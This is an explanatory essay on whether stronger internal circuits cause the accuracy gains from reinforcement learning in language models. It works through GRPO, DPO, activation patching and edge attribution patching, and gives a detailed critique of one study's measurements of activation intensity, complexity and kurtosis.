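# Do stronger internal circuits cause the gains from reinforcement learning in language models, or are they by-products of training?

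## How reinforcement learning changes a language model, and what a circuit is

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that developers usually apply after a large language model has learned from a large body of text and then from example answers. The model produces answers to a set of problems, a checker or a second model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It helps most visibly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for instance, reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

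Why accuracy rises is much less clear. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, scored the internal connections of several models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the scores mostly became larger and more varied. They write that this "may explain" the improvement in mathematics. But training could also produce the larger scores and the better answers separately, or it could mainly make a model use abilities it already had. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the training works and what researchers measure inside a model.

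### Next tokens and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

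Sampling temperature is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at temperature 1.0, and 81.7%, 15.4% and 2.9% at temperature 0.6. The lower temperature keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the least likely one appear about a third as often. An answer to a mathematics problem may take hundreds of sampled tokens, so answers tend to resemble one another more at a low temperature than at a high one. Temperature does not change the model's parameters, so it affects training only when training uses the model's own samples.

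### Supervised fine-tuning, PPO, GRPO and DPO

*DeepSeekMath* puts the common training methods into one form. For each token in a set of answers, every method computes the parameter change that would make that token more probable at that position. It multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results. A positive weight raises the token's probability, and a negative weight lowers it. The methods differ in where the answers come from and how the weights are set.

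Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers collected beforehand, and every token has weight 1. The model learns to reproduce the examples, including any bad steps.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the current model and weights each token by its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a second network, the value function, had predicted at that point. PPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set amount since the answers were sampled.

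Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the value function as an additional copy of the model that takes up memory and has no established recipe for training it well. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does not use a value function. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

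Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from pairs of answers in which people or a program have marked one as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimize this loss for each pair, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

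The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the frozen copy. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The pairs usually sit in a fixed dataset, so the model does not learn from its own current answers, and Lambert therefore does not count DPO as reinforcement learning. DPO is a useful comparison because the model learns from better and worse answers without the constant fresh sampling of PPO and GRPO, which are called online reinforcement learning.

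### One GRPO update, worked through

Suppose the model samples four answers to a question and the checker accepts only the first. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_1 = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} = 1.73, \qquad A_2 = A_3 = A_4 = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} = -0.58$$

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, because the reward doesn't distinguish sound steps from flawed ones. The update therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the correct answer, including any clumsy or mistaken steps that did no harm, and pushes down the probability of every token in the other three, including any sound steps.

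Much of this cancels, though. If all four answers are equally long and begin with the same word, that word gets one push of 1.73 upwards and three of 0.58 downwards, which sum to zero apart from rounding. What is left is a push towards the tokens at which the correct answer parted from the others. (The full objective also has PPO's limit on how far a token may move, and usually a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.)

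Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. With the division, a correct answer in a group that size gets an advantage of 7.9 if it is the only one, and 1.0 if half the answers are correct. Lambert describes a proposal to drop the division because it favours questions that the model gets almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. He notes that rare successes on hard questions would then count for less, and that these may be the most instructive samples in the batch.

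If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, about 34% of groups of four answers will be mixed in this way, as will almost all groups of 64. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, however long training continues.

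Researchers report accuracy in more than one way because of that dependence on occasional success. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 10%, one try succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of 64 tries succeeds 99.9% of the time. If training raises $p$ to 80%, pass@1 rises eightfold but pass@64 barely changes. Raising the probability of good answers that the starting model could already produce is called sharpening. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed findings on whether training does more than sharpen. In some work, starting models catch up with their trained versions at large k, while in other work trained models reach new solutions.

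### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's list separately. Each block reads the residual stream, computes an output and adds it back to the stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls the stream a shared communication channel.

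Because components only ever add, the input of any component is a plain sum. If $e$ is the initial representation of the token and $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ are the outputs of the components in order, then

$$\text{input}_j = e + o_1 + o_2 + \cdots + o_{j-1}$$

This lets researchers draw the model as a graph. Each component is a node, and each term in the sum is an edge from an earlier component to a later one. Counting the initial representation as a source and the final output as a destination, a two-layer model has 15 edges and a 32-layer model has 2,145. Zhang and colleagues draw whole attention and feed-forward blocks as nodes. Finer graphs split each attention block into its parallel parts, the attention heads, and have far more edges.

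Here, removing the edge from component A to component B means subtracting A's output from B's input, while every other component that uses A's output still receives it. The edge has no separate parameter that sets its strength.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the invented example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in a feed-forward block turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Real circuits are much messier. A circuit is also specific to a behaviour and a range of inputs, so the one that completes this phrase may play no part in arithmetic. Researchers don't usually claim that a circuit they have found is the smallest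 set of components that could produce the behaviour.

### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, researchers remove part of a model and see what stops working. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Both methods can make an important component look unimportant, because some models contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

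Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the state from another run, which lets researchers test for specific information. One example uses two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the second and overwrites one state with the saved version. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that state carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Anything the two prompts share, such as the language and the kind of fact, cannot account for the shift.

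Zhao expresses the result as the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is +4 in the Louvre run and −2 in the Colosseum run, and the patch raises the Colosseum figure to +2.5. The patch has then closed 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75%.

Patching a state from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. In the Nobel circuit, with random words as the corrupted input, restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back. Restoring the attention head's output alone does not, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". Corrupting either output removes the answer, so a researcher who ran only the first kind of test would miss the head. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review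 of the field, explains that the same technique also works on single edges, where it is called path patching.

### Driver or by-product

With these pieces the disagreement fits into two small diagrams.

Driver: reinforcement learning → changed circuits → higher accuracy

By-product: changed circuits ← reinforcement learning → higher accuracy

Reinforcement learning may raise accuracy by changing the model's circuits, or it may change both the circuits and accuracy without the circuit changes contributing to the gain.

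Circuit strength and performance both rise after training under either diagram, so measuring a model before and after can't establish which one is correct. If longer training raises both further, snapshots taken during training will also show them rising together, perhaps very closely, whichever diagram is right. Repeating the comparison on other models shows that the pattern is general, but not whether the stronger circuits cause the gains.

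A model's answers come from its internal computation, so some internal change must produce the gain in accuracy. The question is whether the changes that researchers have measured, the larger and more varied connection scores, are the ones that produce it. In the by-product diagram, the arrow from training to accuracy also passes through the inside of the model, but through something that those scores do not capture.

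Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by changing the circuits while leaving training as it was. One test is to return the measured changes in the trained model to their earlier values. Accuracy should then fall towards its old level if the changes drive the gain, but stay up if they are by-products. Another test is to put the changes into the model from before reinforcement learning and see whether accuracy rises. The intervention has to act on the circuits directly, because a different training recipe would alter the first cause in both diagrams, and circuits and accuracy may then change together again.

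Neither test gives a clear answer. Disrupting almost any part of a network lowers accuracy, so a drop means little unless equally large but unrelated changes do less damage. Both diagrams can also be partly true, with some of the gain passing through the measured circuits and the rest bypassing them. In that case, it is more useful to estimate the proportion that passes through the circuits. This requires mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for measuring how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate variable.

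## What was found: stronger and more varied internal activity after reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues report larger and more varied edge scores from four pairs of models, each with one model from before a final stage of training and one from after it. How much the scores reveal about circuits depends on how the researchers calculated them and which text they used.

### Scoring one edge

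Exact ablation measures an edge's importance by how much worse the model predicts a given text without it. The measure of prediction error is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token, averaged over the text. If $O$ is the output of the sending component, $H$ the input of the receiving component and $y$ the text, the exact score is the loss without the edge minus the loss with it:

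$$I_{\text{exact}}(O,H) = \mathcal{L}(y; f_{\text{without edge}}) - \mathcal{L}(y; f)$$

This takes a separate run of the model for every edge. DeepSeek-Math, one of the models in the study, has 30 layers and therefore 1,891 edges between its attention and feed-forward blocks.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these scores from one run forwards and one backwards. The backward run produces the gradient $\nabla_H \mathcal{L}$, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each number in $H$ changes. EAP assumes that this rate stays constant while $O$ is subtracted from $H$ entirely:

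$$I_{\text{EAP}}(O,H) = -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. A positive score means removing the edge should raise the loss, so the edge helps the model predict the text. A negative score means the model should predict the text better without the edge.

Suppose $H$ has only two entries, 1 and 0.5, and the model chooses between two tokens. Its logit for the first token exceeds its logit for the second by $m = h_1 + 2h_2 = 2$. It then gives the first token a probability of 88.1%, and if the text contains that token, the loss is 0.127. The gradient is $-(1-0.881)$ times $(1, 2)$, or $(-0.119, -0.238)$. Two of the components that feed into $H$ are A, with output $(0.5, 0.25)$, and B, with output $(0.5, -0.5)$:

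$$I_A = 0.119 \times 0.5 + 0.238 \times 0.25 = 0.119$$

$$I_B = 0.119 \times 0.5 - 0.238 \times 0.5 = -0.060$$

Actually removing A lowers $m$ to 1 and raises the loss by 0.186, while removing B raises $m$ to 2.5 and lowers the loss by 0.048. EAP's estimates have the right direction, but they understate A's effect by about a third and overstate B's by about a quarter, because the slope of the loss changes with $m$. In a real model, EAP does the same calculation for thousands of entries at every token position and adds up the products.

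### Choosing the questions and the text

Both models in a pair answer each question, and Zhang and colleagues keep only the questions that both answer correctly. They then require each answer to be between 0.5 and 1.5 times the mean length for that pair and dataset, and the two answers to a question to differ by less than half their average length. If the mean is 200 tokens, answers of 120 and 180 tokens pass, but answers of 120 and 220 tokens fail because they differ by 100 tokens, which is more than half their average (85). They randomly draw 100 of the remaining questions for each dataset and truncation length.

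Zhang and colleagues scored only the beginning of each answer, cutting it off at a fraction $\alpha$ of the mean length, with $\alpha$ set to 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. If the mean is 200 tokens, the cuts come after 6, 20, 60 and 100 tokens. This truncation saves memory and gives both models in a pair the same number of scored tokens. But even an $\alpha$ of 0.5 covers only the first half of an average answer, so the scores usually leave out the last steps and the final result.

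The text on which they score a model is the model's own answer. Where $s_t$ is the token that the model itself wrote at position $t$ and $T$ is the cut, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t)$$

The loss formula does not use a reference solution. The loss is low when a model assigns high probability to its own output, and correctness affects it only through the filter on questions.

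### Intensity, complexity and kurtosis

For each of the $n = 100$ answers, the edge scores form a table $W^{(k)}$ with a row for each of $n_o$ outputs and a column for each of $n_i$ inputs. Activation intensity is the mean absolute score over all answers and edges:

$$\text{Intensity} = \frac{1}{n\, n_o n_i}\sum_{k,o,i}\left|W^{(k)}_{oi}\right|$$

In the toy example, the intensity would be $(0.119 + 0.060)/2$, or about 0.09. The name is a little misleading, because a change in the gradient can change the intensity even when the component's output stays the same.

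Information complexity is an entropy. Zhang and colleagues pool the absolute scores from all answers, sort them into the $B$ bins of a histogram, and compute the following from the share $p_b$ in each bin, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero:

$$\text{Complexity} = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log(p_b + \epsilon)$$

The complexity is practically zero if every score falls into one bin, and it grows as the scores spread over more bins. On one dataset, the Mistral model's complexity is 0.045 before reinforcement learning and 0.322 afterwards. If there were only two bins, 0.045 would mean that one bin held a little over 99% of the scores, and 0.322 would mean a split of roughly 90% to 10%.

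The last measure, distribution kurtosis, captures how far a few extreme scores dominate. For each answer, with $\mu$ as the mean score, it is

$$\text{Kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean of } (W_{oi} - \mu)^4}{\left(\text{mean of } (W_{oi} - \mu)^2\right)^2} - 3$$

and Zhang and colleagues average the result over answers. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero. The values in the study run into the hundreds, because most edges score close to nothing and a handful score very highly. If one edge in 308 had some fixed score and all the others had zero, the kurtosis would be 303, and with one edge in 194 it would be 189. Those are the figures for DeepSeek-Math on the MATH problems before and after reinforcement learning, so the scores remain very concentrated even after the change.

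Kurtosis has one practical advantage over intensity, because a change that only rescales the gradient does not affect it. For example, doubling every score doubles the intensity but leaves the kurtosis unchanged.

### The results

All four pairs have about seven billion parameters. DeepSeek-Math was trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The Mistral pair was trained with PPO on the same two datasets, with a second model rewarding each step of the reasoning. The model the study calls Distilled-Qwen was first trained on answers from a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and then with GRPO on mathematics and code. Only the Qwen2.5 pair had DPO as its final stage. Zhang and colleagues tested all four pairs on GSM8K, MATH and College Math.

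The table gives their results at the longest cut for which each pair has a value. Some longer cuts did not fit in GPU memory.

| Pair and final stage | Dataset | $\alpha$ | Intensity (×10⁻⁴) | Complexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | MATH | 0.5 | 5.64 → 6.02 | 0.271 → 0.293 | 303 → 189 |
| | College Math | 0.5 | 5.87 → 5.99 | 0.253 → 0.283 | 331 → 212 |
| | GSM8K | 0.5 | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
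| Mistral, PPO | MATH | 0.5 | 3.58 → 4.05 | 0.045 → 0.322 | 285 → 220 |
| | College Math | 0.5 | 3.87 → 4.47 | 0.268 → 0.343 | 254 → 222 |
| | GSM8K | 0.5 | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Distilled-Qwen, GRPO | MATH | 0.1 | 4.51 → 5.59 | 0.111 → 0.196 | 1,270 → 920 |
| | College Math | 0.1 | 5.15 → 5.76 | 0.132 → 0.164 | 1,150 → 888 |
| | GSM8K | 0.1 | 6.71 → 7.72 | 0.160 → 0.264 | 766 → 560 |
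| Qwen2.5, DPO | MATH | 0.3 | 4.39 → 4.21 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 849 → 761 |
| | College Math | 0.5 | 3.71 → 3.53 | 0.111 → 0.105 | 915 → 748 |
| | GSM8K | 0.5 | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

For the three online pairs, intensity and complexity rise and kurtosis falls in every row. Intensity rises moderately, from 2% for DeepSeek-Math on College Math to 24% for Distilled-Qwen on MATH. Kurtosis falls by between 13% and 38%.

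The results are less consistent at shorter cuts. Across all datasets and cuts, the online pairs provide 30 comparisons for each measure. Intensity rises in 26, complexity rises in 24, and kurtosis falls in 27. Nine of the 13 exceptions occur at the shortest cut and none at the longest, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern is fairly robust. On College Math, DeepSeek-Math's intensity falls at three of the four cuts (from 2.36×10⁻³ to 2.22×10⁻³ at the shortest) and rises only at the longest. This might be because its reinforcement learning did not include College Math, but Mistral trained on the same two datasets, and its intensity rises about as much on College Math as on MATH.

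The 30 comparisons are also far from independent, because they come from three trained models and a longer cut contains the same kind of opening as a shorter one. The results table has no error bars, so readers can't tell whether a 2% rise over 100 questions is larger than the variation that another 100 questions would produce.

Mistral at the shortest cut is a special case. On MATH, its intensity nearly quadruples, from 9.47×10⁻⁷ before PPO to 3.61×10⁻⁶ after, but both values are several hundred times lower than at the next cut. This is probably because its answers open with a few formulaic words that the model predicts almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any gradient. All three cases in which kurtosis rises also come from Mistral at the shortest cut.

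Zhang and colleagues describe the DPO pair as lacking a stable pattern, although DPO also improved that pair's accuracy on most benchmarks. The description fits intensity and complexity. Intensity rises in 3 of 11 comparisons, falls in 7 and stays level in 1, and no change exceeds 5%. Complexity rises in 6 and falls in 5. Kurtosis, however, falls in all 11, by 9% to 18%. These drops are smaller than in most of the online comparisons but more consistent than in the Mistral pair. DPO, like online reinforcement learning, can therefore make the distribution of scores less concentrated, and the contrast between DPO and the other methods is mainly in intensity.

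The study also measured how much edge scores varied between answers, by correlating the tables of scores from different answers for each model and subtracting the mean correlation from one. This figure was higher after online reinforcement learning, so the high-scoring edges differed more from one problem to the next. The entropy of the scores on the edges leaving each component also rose in most combinations of model, dataset and cut.

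### How closely EAP matches exact ablation

The toy example had a single curve between the edge and the loss, but a real model has dozens of layers between them. Several groups have measured how far EAP's estimates depart from exact results in real models.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used EAP to find circuits that earlier researchers had mapped by hand. Averaged over three tasks, EAP recovered those circuits better than slower methods that run the model again for each edge. But its estimates of the size of each effect were poor. On a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, EAP agreed only weakly with exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the slope of the best-fitting line was 0.531, which Syed and colleagues read as EAP overstating effects about twofold. Activation intensity is an average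 of these estimates, so EAP's success at finding circuits is little support for using it as a measure.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared EAP with exact patching on six simple tasks in GPT-2 small. They tested whether each circuit was faithful, meaning that the model behaves the same way when researchers corrupt every edge outside the circuit. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges (counting each attention head separately). This was partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first feed-forward block too low, although the task depends on that edge.

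A flat gradient can produce that kind of error. If the loss barely changes as an edge begins to weaken but changes sharply later, EAP measures only the flat part and gives the edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the original, a variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"). EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact ones on every task, and plain EAP's correlation was always lower. Zhang and colleagues use a single gradient, as plain EAP does.

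Zhang and colleagues also depart from the usual form of EAP in a way that probably adds error. Syed and colleagues, and Hanna and colleagues, run the model on two matched prompts and multiply the gradient by the difference between a component's outputs in the two runs. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by the whole output, which corresponds to zero ablation. This is understandable, because matched prompts are hard to construct for multi-step behaviour, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, and there is no obvious way to make one for a page of mathematical reasoning. But Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning that zero ablation can push a model outside its normal range, so that it breaks even when the ablated component was unimportant.

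The whole output is usually also a larger change than the difference between two similar runs, and the size of the change matters. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (a different Zhang), analysed the error of estimates like EAP's. If $\delta$ is the change to an internal state and $\mathbf{H}$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, the leading part of the error is

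$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\mathbf{H}\,\delta$$

Doubling the change quadruples this term. It comes mostly from the non-linear response of the rest of the network, and the curvature at the component itself hardly predicts it. Zhang and Wang compute the term directly and add it to the estimate. For component A in the toy example, the term is 0.052, which raises the estimate from 0.119 to 0.172, much closer to the exact 0.186. They also divide the term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate itself. A's score is 0.44. In Llama-3.1-8B, which is slightly larger than the models Zhang and colleagues studied, applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

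Scores also vary from one input to the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact scores for every edge in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must work out who receives something in a sentence. Even these exact scores varied strongly between sentences of the same kind, so an edge doesn't have one fixed importance that a better method would find. EAP also added noise. When they resampled the data or changed EAP's settings, they often got very different circuits. They recommend repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting how much the results vary.

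An average over 100 answers and well over a thousand edges is steadier than the score of any single edge. Errors that affect both models of a pair equally would also cancel in the comparison. But training may change the curvature of the loss and therefore EAP's error, which could account for part of a 7% rise. Exact ablation could check this with little compute. Because Zhang and colleagues treat whole blocks as components, ablating every edge in DeepSeek-Math on ten answers would need about 19,000 forward runs on short texts.

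### What the average leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate intensity would not measure how much the edges help, because it uses absolute values. An edge that makes the text harder to predict counts as much as one that makes it easier. If component B in the toy example became twice as disruptive, its score would go from −0.060 to −0.119 and the mean absolute score would rise from 0.09 to 0.12. The circuit would be stronger by this measure but would predict the text less well.

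Hanna and colleagues also choose edges by absolute score, because they want complete circuits and some components counteract the others. Researchers mapping a circuit can still check the sign of each edge, but averaging absolute values discards the signs. Reporting separate means for the positive and negative scores would show whether helpful edges account for the rise, but Zhang and colleagues do not do this.

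More importantly, the filter on questions keeps only those that a model could already answer before reinforcement learning, so it excludes the newly solved ones. The filter has a sound purpose, since comparing a correct answer with a wrong one would mix differences between the models with differences in success. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, DeepSeek-Math's accuracy on MATH rose from 46.2% to 52.6%, so at least 6.4% of the problems must have changed from wrong to right, and none of these could have contributed to the scores. If the sample comes from the same problems, it represents at most the 46.2% that the earlier model solved.

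The measurements therefore describe only how reinforcement learning changes the processing of problems the model could already solve. The same change might occur on the newly solved problems, and might even be larger there, but these data don't show whether it does. One way to find out would be to score both models on a correct solution to each newly solved problem, though each model would then no longer be scored on its own text.

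### What it means to score a model on its own text

The two models in a pair write different answers, even to questions that both get right. For example, one may write an equation where the other explains in words. The "before" and "after" scores therefore come from different text as well as different models, and either difference could affect the scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that just rephrasing an input can lead EAP-type methods to substantially different circuits within a single model. The greater variety in internal activity between answers after reinforcement learning could also come from the text, because more varied text would probably produce more varied scores even if the model's parameters had not changed.

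Scoring a model on its own text has a subtler consequence, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss but which follows from their formula. In the toy example the text contained the first token, which has a probability of 88.1%, and component A scored 0.119. If the model samples at temperature 1.0, it will write the second token the other 11.9% of the time. The gradient then points the opposite way and is larger, and A scores −0.881. The average over both cases is

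$$0.881 \times 0.119 + 0.119 \times (-0.881) = 0$$

The same holds for every edge in any model that samples from its unmodified probabilities. Averaged over all the texts that the model might write, its own probabilities give the lowest possible loss, so a very small change to any edge has no first-order effect on the average loss. Syed and colleagues describe a related problem when researchers measure how far an ablated model's predictions depart from the intact model's. Before any ablation, that distance is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

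Individual scores are not zero, but under this kind of sampling, whether an edge scores as helpful or harmful depends on which tokens the model happened to draw. The size of the swings is still meaningful, because an edge that strongly affects the model's probabilities will have large scores in both directions. Intensity therefore measures how sensitive the output is to the edges, not how much they contribute to a good answer. Sampling at a lower temperature, or always taking the most probable token, would favour positive scores and weaken this effect. Keeping only correct answers also somewhat disturbs the balance between positive and negative scores.

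The published numbers are consistent with tokens' contributions to an edge score partly cancelling out. Averaging over five times as many tokens would shrink the score by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, if each contribution had a random sign, but would hardly shrink it if they all had the same sign. Between $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the text becomes five times as long and intensity falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.5 in every model for which both values exist. Other causes could produce a similar decline, such as the first words of an answer depending more on each edge than later words do. Still, it would be unwise to interpret a high intensity as many edges contributing steadily to the solution.

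Intensity also depends on the model's confidence, because the gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the token in the text. If the margin $m$ in the toy example were 4 instead of 2, the model would give the first token a probability of 98.2%, and component A would score 0.018 instead of 0.119 with exactly the same output. Other things equal, then, a model that is more confident in the tokens it generates should have a lower intensity. If reinforcement learning makes models more confident, that alone does not explain why intensity rises, and the components' contributions may have grown more than the rise in intensity suggests.

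However, training can also make a model more confident by enlarging all its logits, which makes the gradient steeper as well. Doubling the logits raises the score of a component like A from 0.378 to 0.538 for an uncertain choice with a margin of 0.5, but lowers it from 0.119 to 0.036 for a choice with a margin of 2. The net effect on intensity depends on how many uncertain tokens an answer contains. Higher or lower intensity is therefore hard to interpret when models differ in confidence, unless researchers also report the loss or match tokens by probability.

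A crossed design, in which both models score both sets of answers, would separate the effect of the model from that of the text. For DeepSeek-Math on MATH at the longest cut, only two of these four combinations have values.

| Intensity (×10⁻⁴) | Answers by the model before GRPO | Answers by the model after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model before GRPO | 5.64 | not measured |
| Model after GRPO | not measured | 6.02 |

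The rise from 5.64 to 6.02 would come entirely from differences in the text if both models scored 5.64 on the earlier model's answers and 6.02 on the later model's answers. It would come from the change in the model if the earlier model scored 5.64 on both sets of answers and the later model scored 6.02 on both.

Real results would be less clean, because each model assigns lower probabilities to some tokens in the other model's answers. Those tokens produce steeper gradients, which would raise both of the missing values. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the two models within each column and averaging the two differences. The increase then affects each model once, and it cancels if it is about equally large for both. Solutions written by people would provide a third text that neither model produced. Because such solutions exist for problems of every difficulty, researchers could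 also include the newly solved questions that the filter removes.

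## The case that strengthened circuits drive the gains

The higher edge scores may reflect a change in the models and not just in the text they wrote. Zhang and colleagues believe that such a change helps produce the gains. They hypothesize that exploration during training "drives the activation and consolidation of beneficial internal circuits", and that this raises accuracy.

### From sampled answers to new pathways

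A model that samples several solutions to a problem will sometimes depart from its usual method, for example by setting up an equation where it normally works through cases. The checker rewards the attempts that reach the right answer, and GRPO gives a large weight to a rare success on a hard problem. The update then strengthens the components that produced that success, including some that the usual method hardly uses. Over thousands of problems, this should bring dormant circuits into use and make the model less dependent on a few dominant pathways.

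Zhang and colleagues suggest that the result is a more redundant and flexible flow of information. Redundancy could matter a great deal in long solutions. If a solution has ten steps and a single pathway supplies the right fact 90% of the time, all ten steps succeed in 35% of attempts. If a second, independent pathway is equally reliable and either one is enough, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole solution 90% of the time. Real pathways are unlikely to be independent, so the benefit would be smaller. Flexibility means that the model can use different pathways for different problems, which would help most on problems unlike those in training.

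However, a rise in activation intensity is poor evidence of redundancy. Suppose one pathway raises the correct token's logit to 3 above that of its only competitor. Removing it cuts this margin to 0 and raises the loss by 0.645. If a second pathway adds another 3, removing either one cuts the margin from 6 to 3 and raises the loss by only 0.046. EAP's estimate for an edge also falls, from 0.142 to 0.007. Other things equal, a backup pathway should therefore lower activation intensity. The fall in kurtosis fits redundancy better, because scores are more equal when two pathways contribute to the logit than when one provides the whole contribution.

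### Why only online training should have this effect

Zhang and colleagues base their comparison of training methods on the common form from *DeepSeekMath*:

$$\text{update} = \underset{(x,\,y)\text{ from }D}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer of $n$ tokens and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The methods differ only in the data source $D$, which supplies the answers, and the gradient coefficient $c_t$, which weights each token's parameter change.

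| Method | Data source | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed example answers | 1 |
| DPO | Fixed pairs of answers, sampled once from the starting model | $+w$ in the preferred answer, $-w$ in the rejected one |
| GRPO | New answers from the current model | The answer's advantage, plus a correction if training penalizes drift |

Differentiating the DPO loss gives the DPO weight, $w = 1-\sigma(m)$, apart from a constant factor, where $m$ is the number inside the loss's brackets. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the model and the frozen copy are identical. It falls to 0.12 for a pair with $m = 2$, which the model already ranks correctly, and rises to 0.88 for a pair with $m = -2$.

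Like GRPO and unlike SFT, DPO therefore uses weights that can be negative and that change as the model learns. In this scheme, DPO differs from online training only in its data source, and Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on that difference. They place DPO closer to SFT and argue that training on a fixed set of answers cannot "activate a broader range of neural pathways".

Generating new answers during training could matter because they reflect changes in the model. Suppose a model uses an unusual but reliable method in 10% of its answers. A group of eight answers contains 0.8 such answers on average. If training raises the method's share to 50%, the next groups contain four on average, and GRPO can start to distinguish good versions of the method from poor ones. A fixed dataset of the model's original answers would still contain 0.8 per group.

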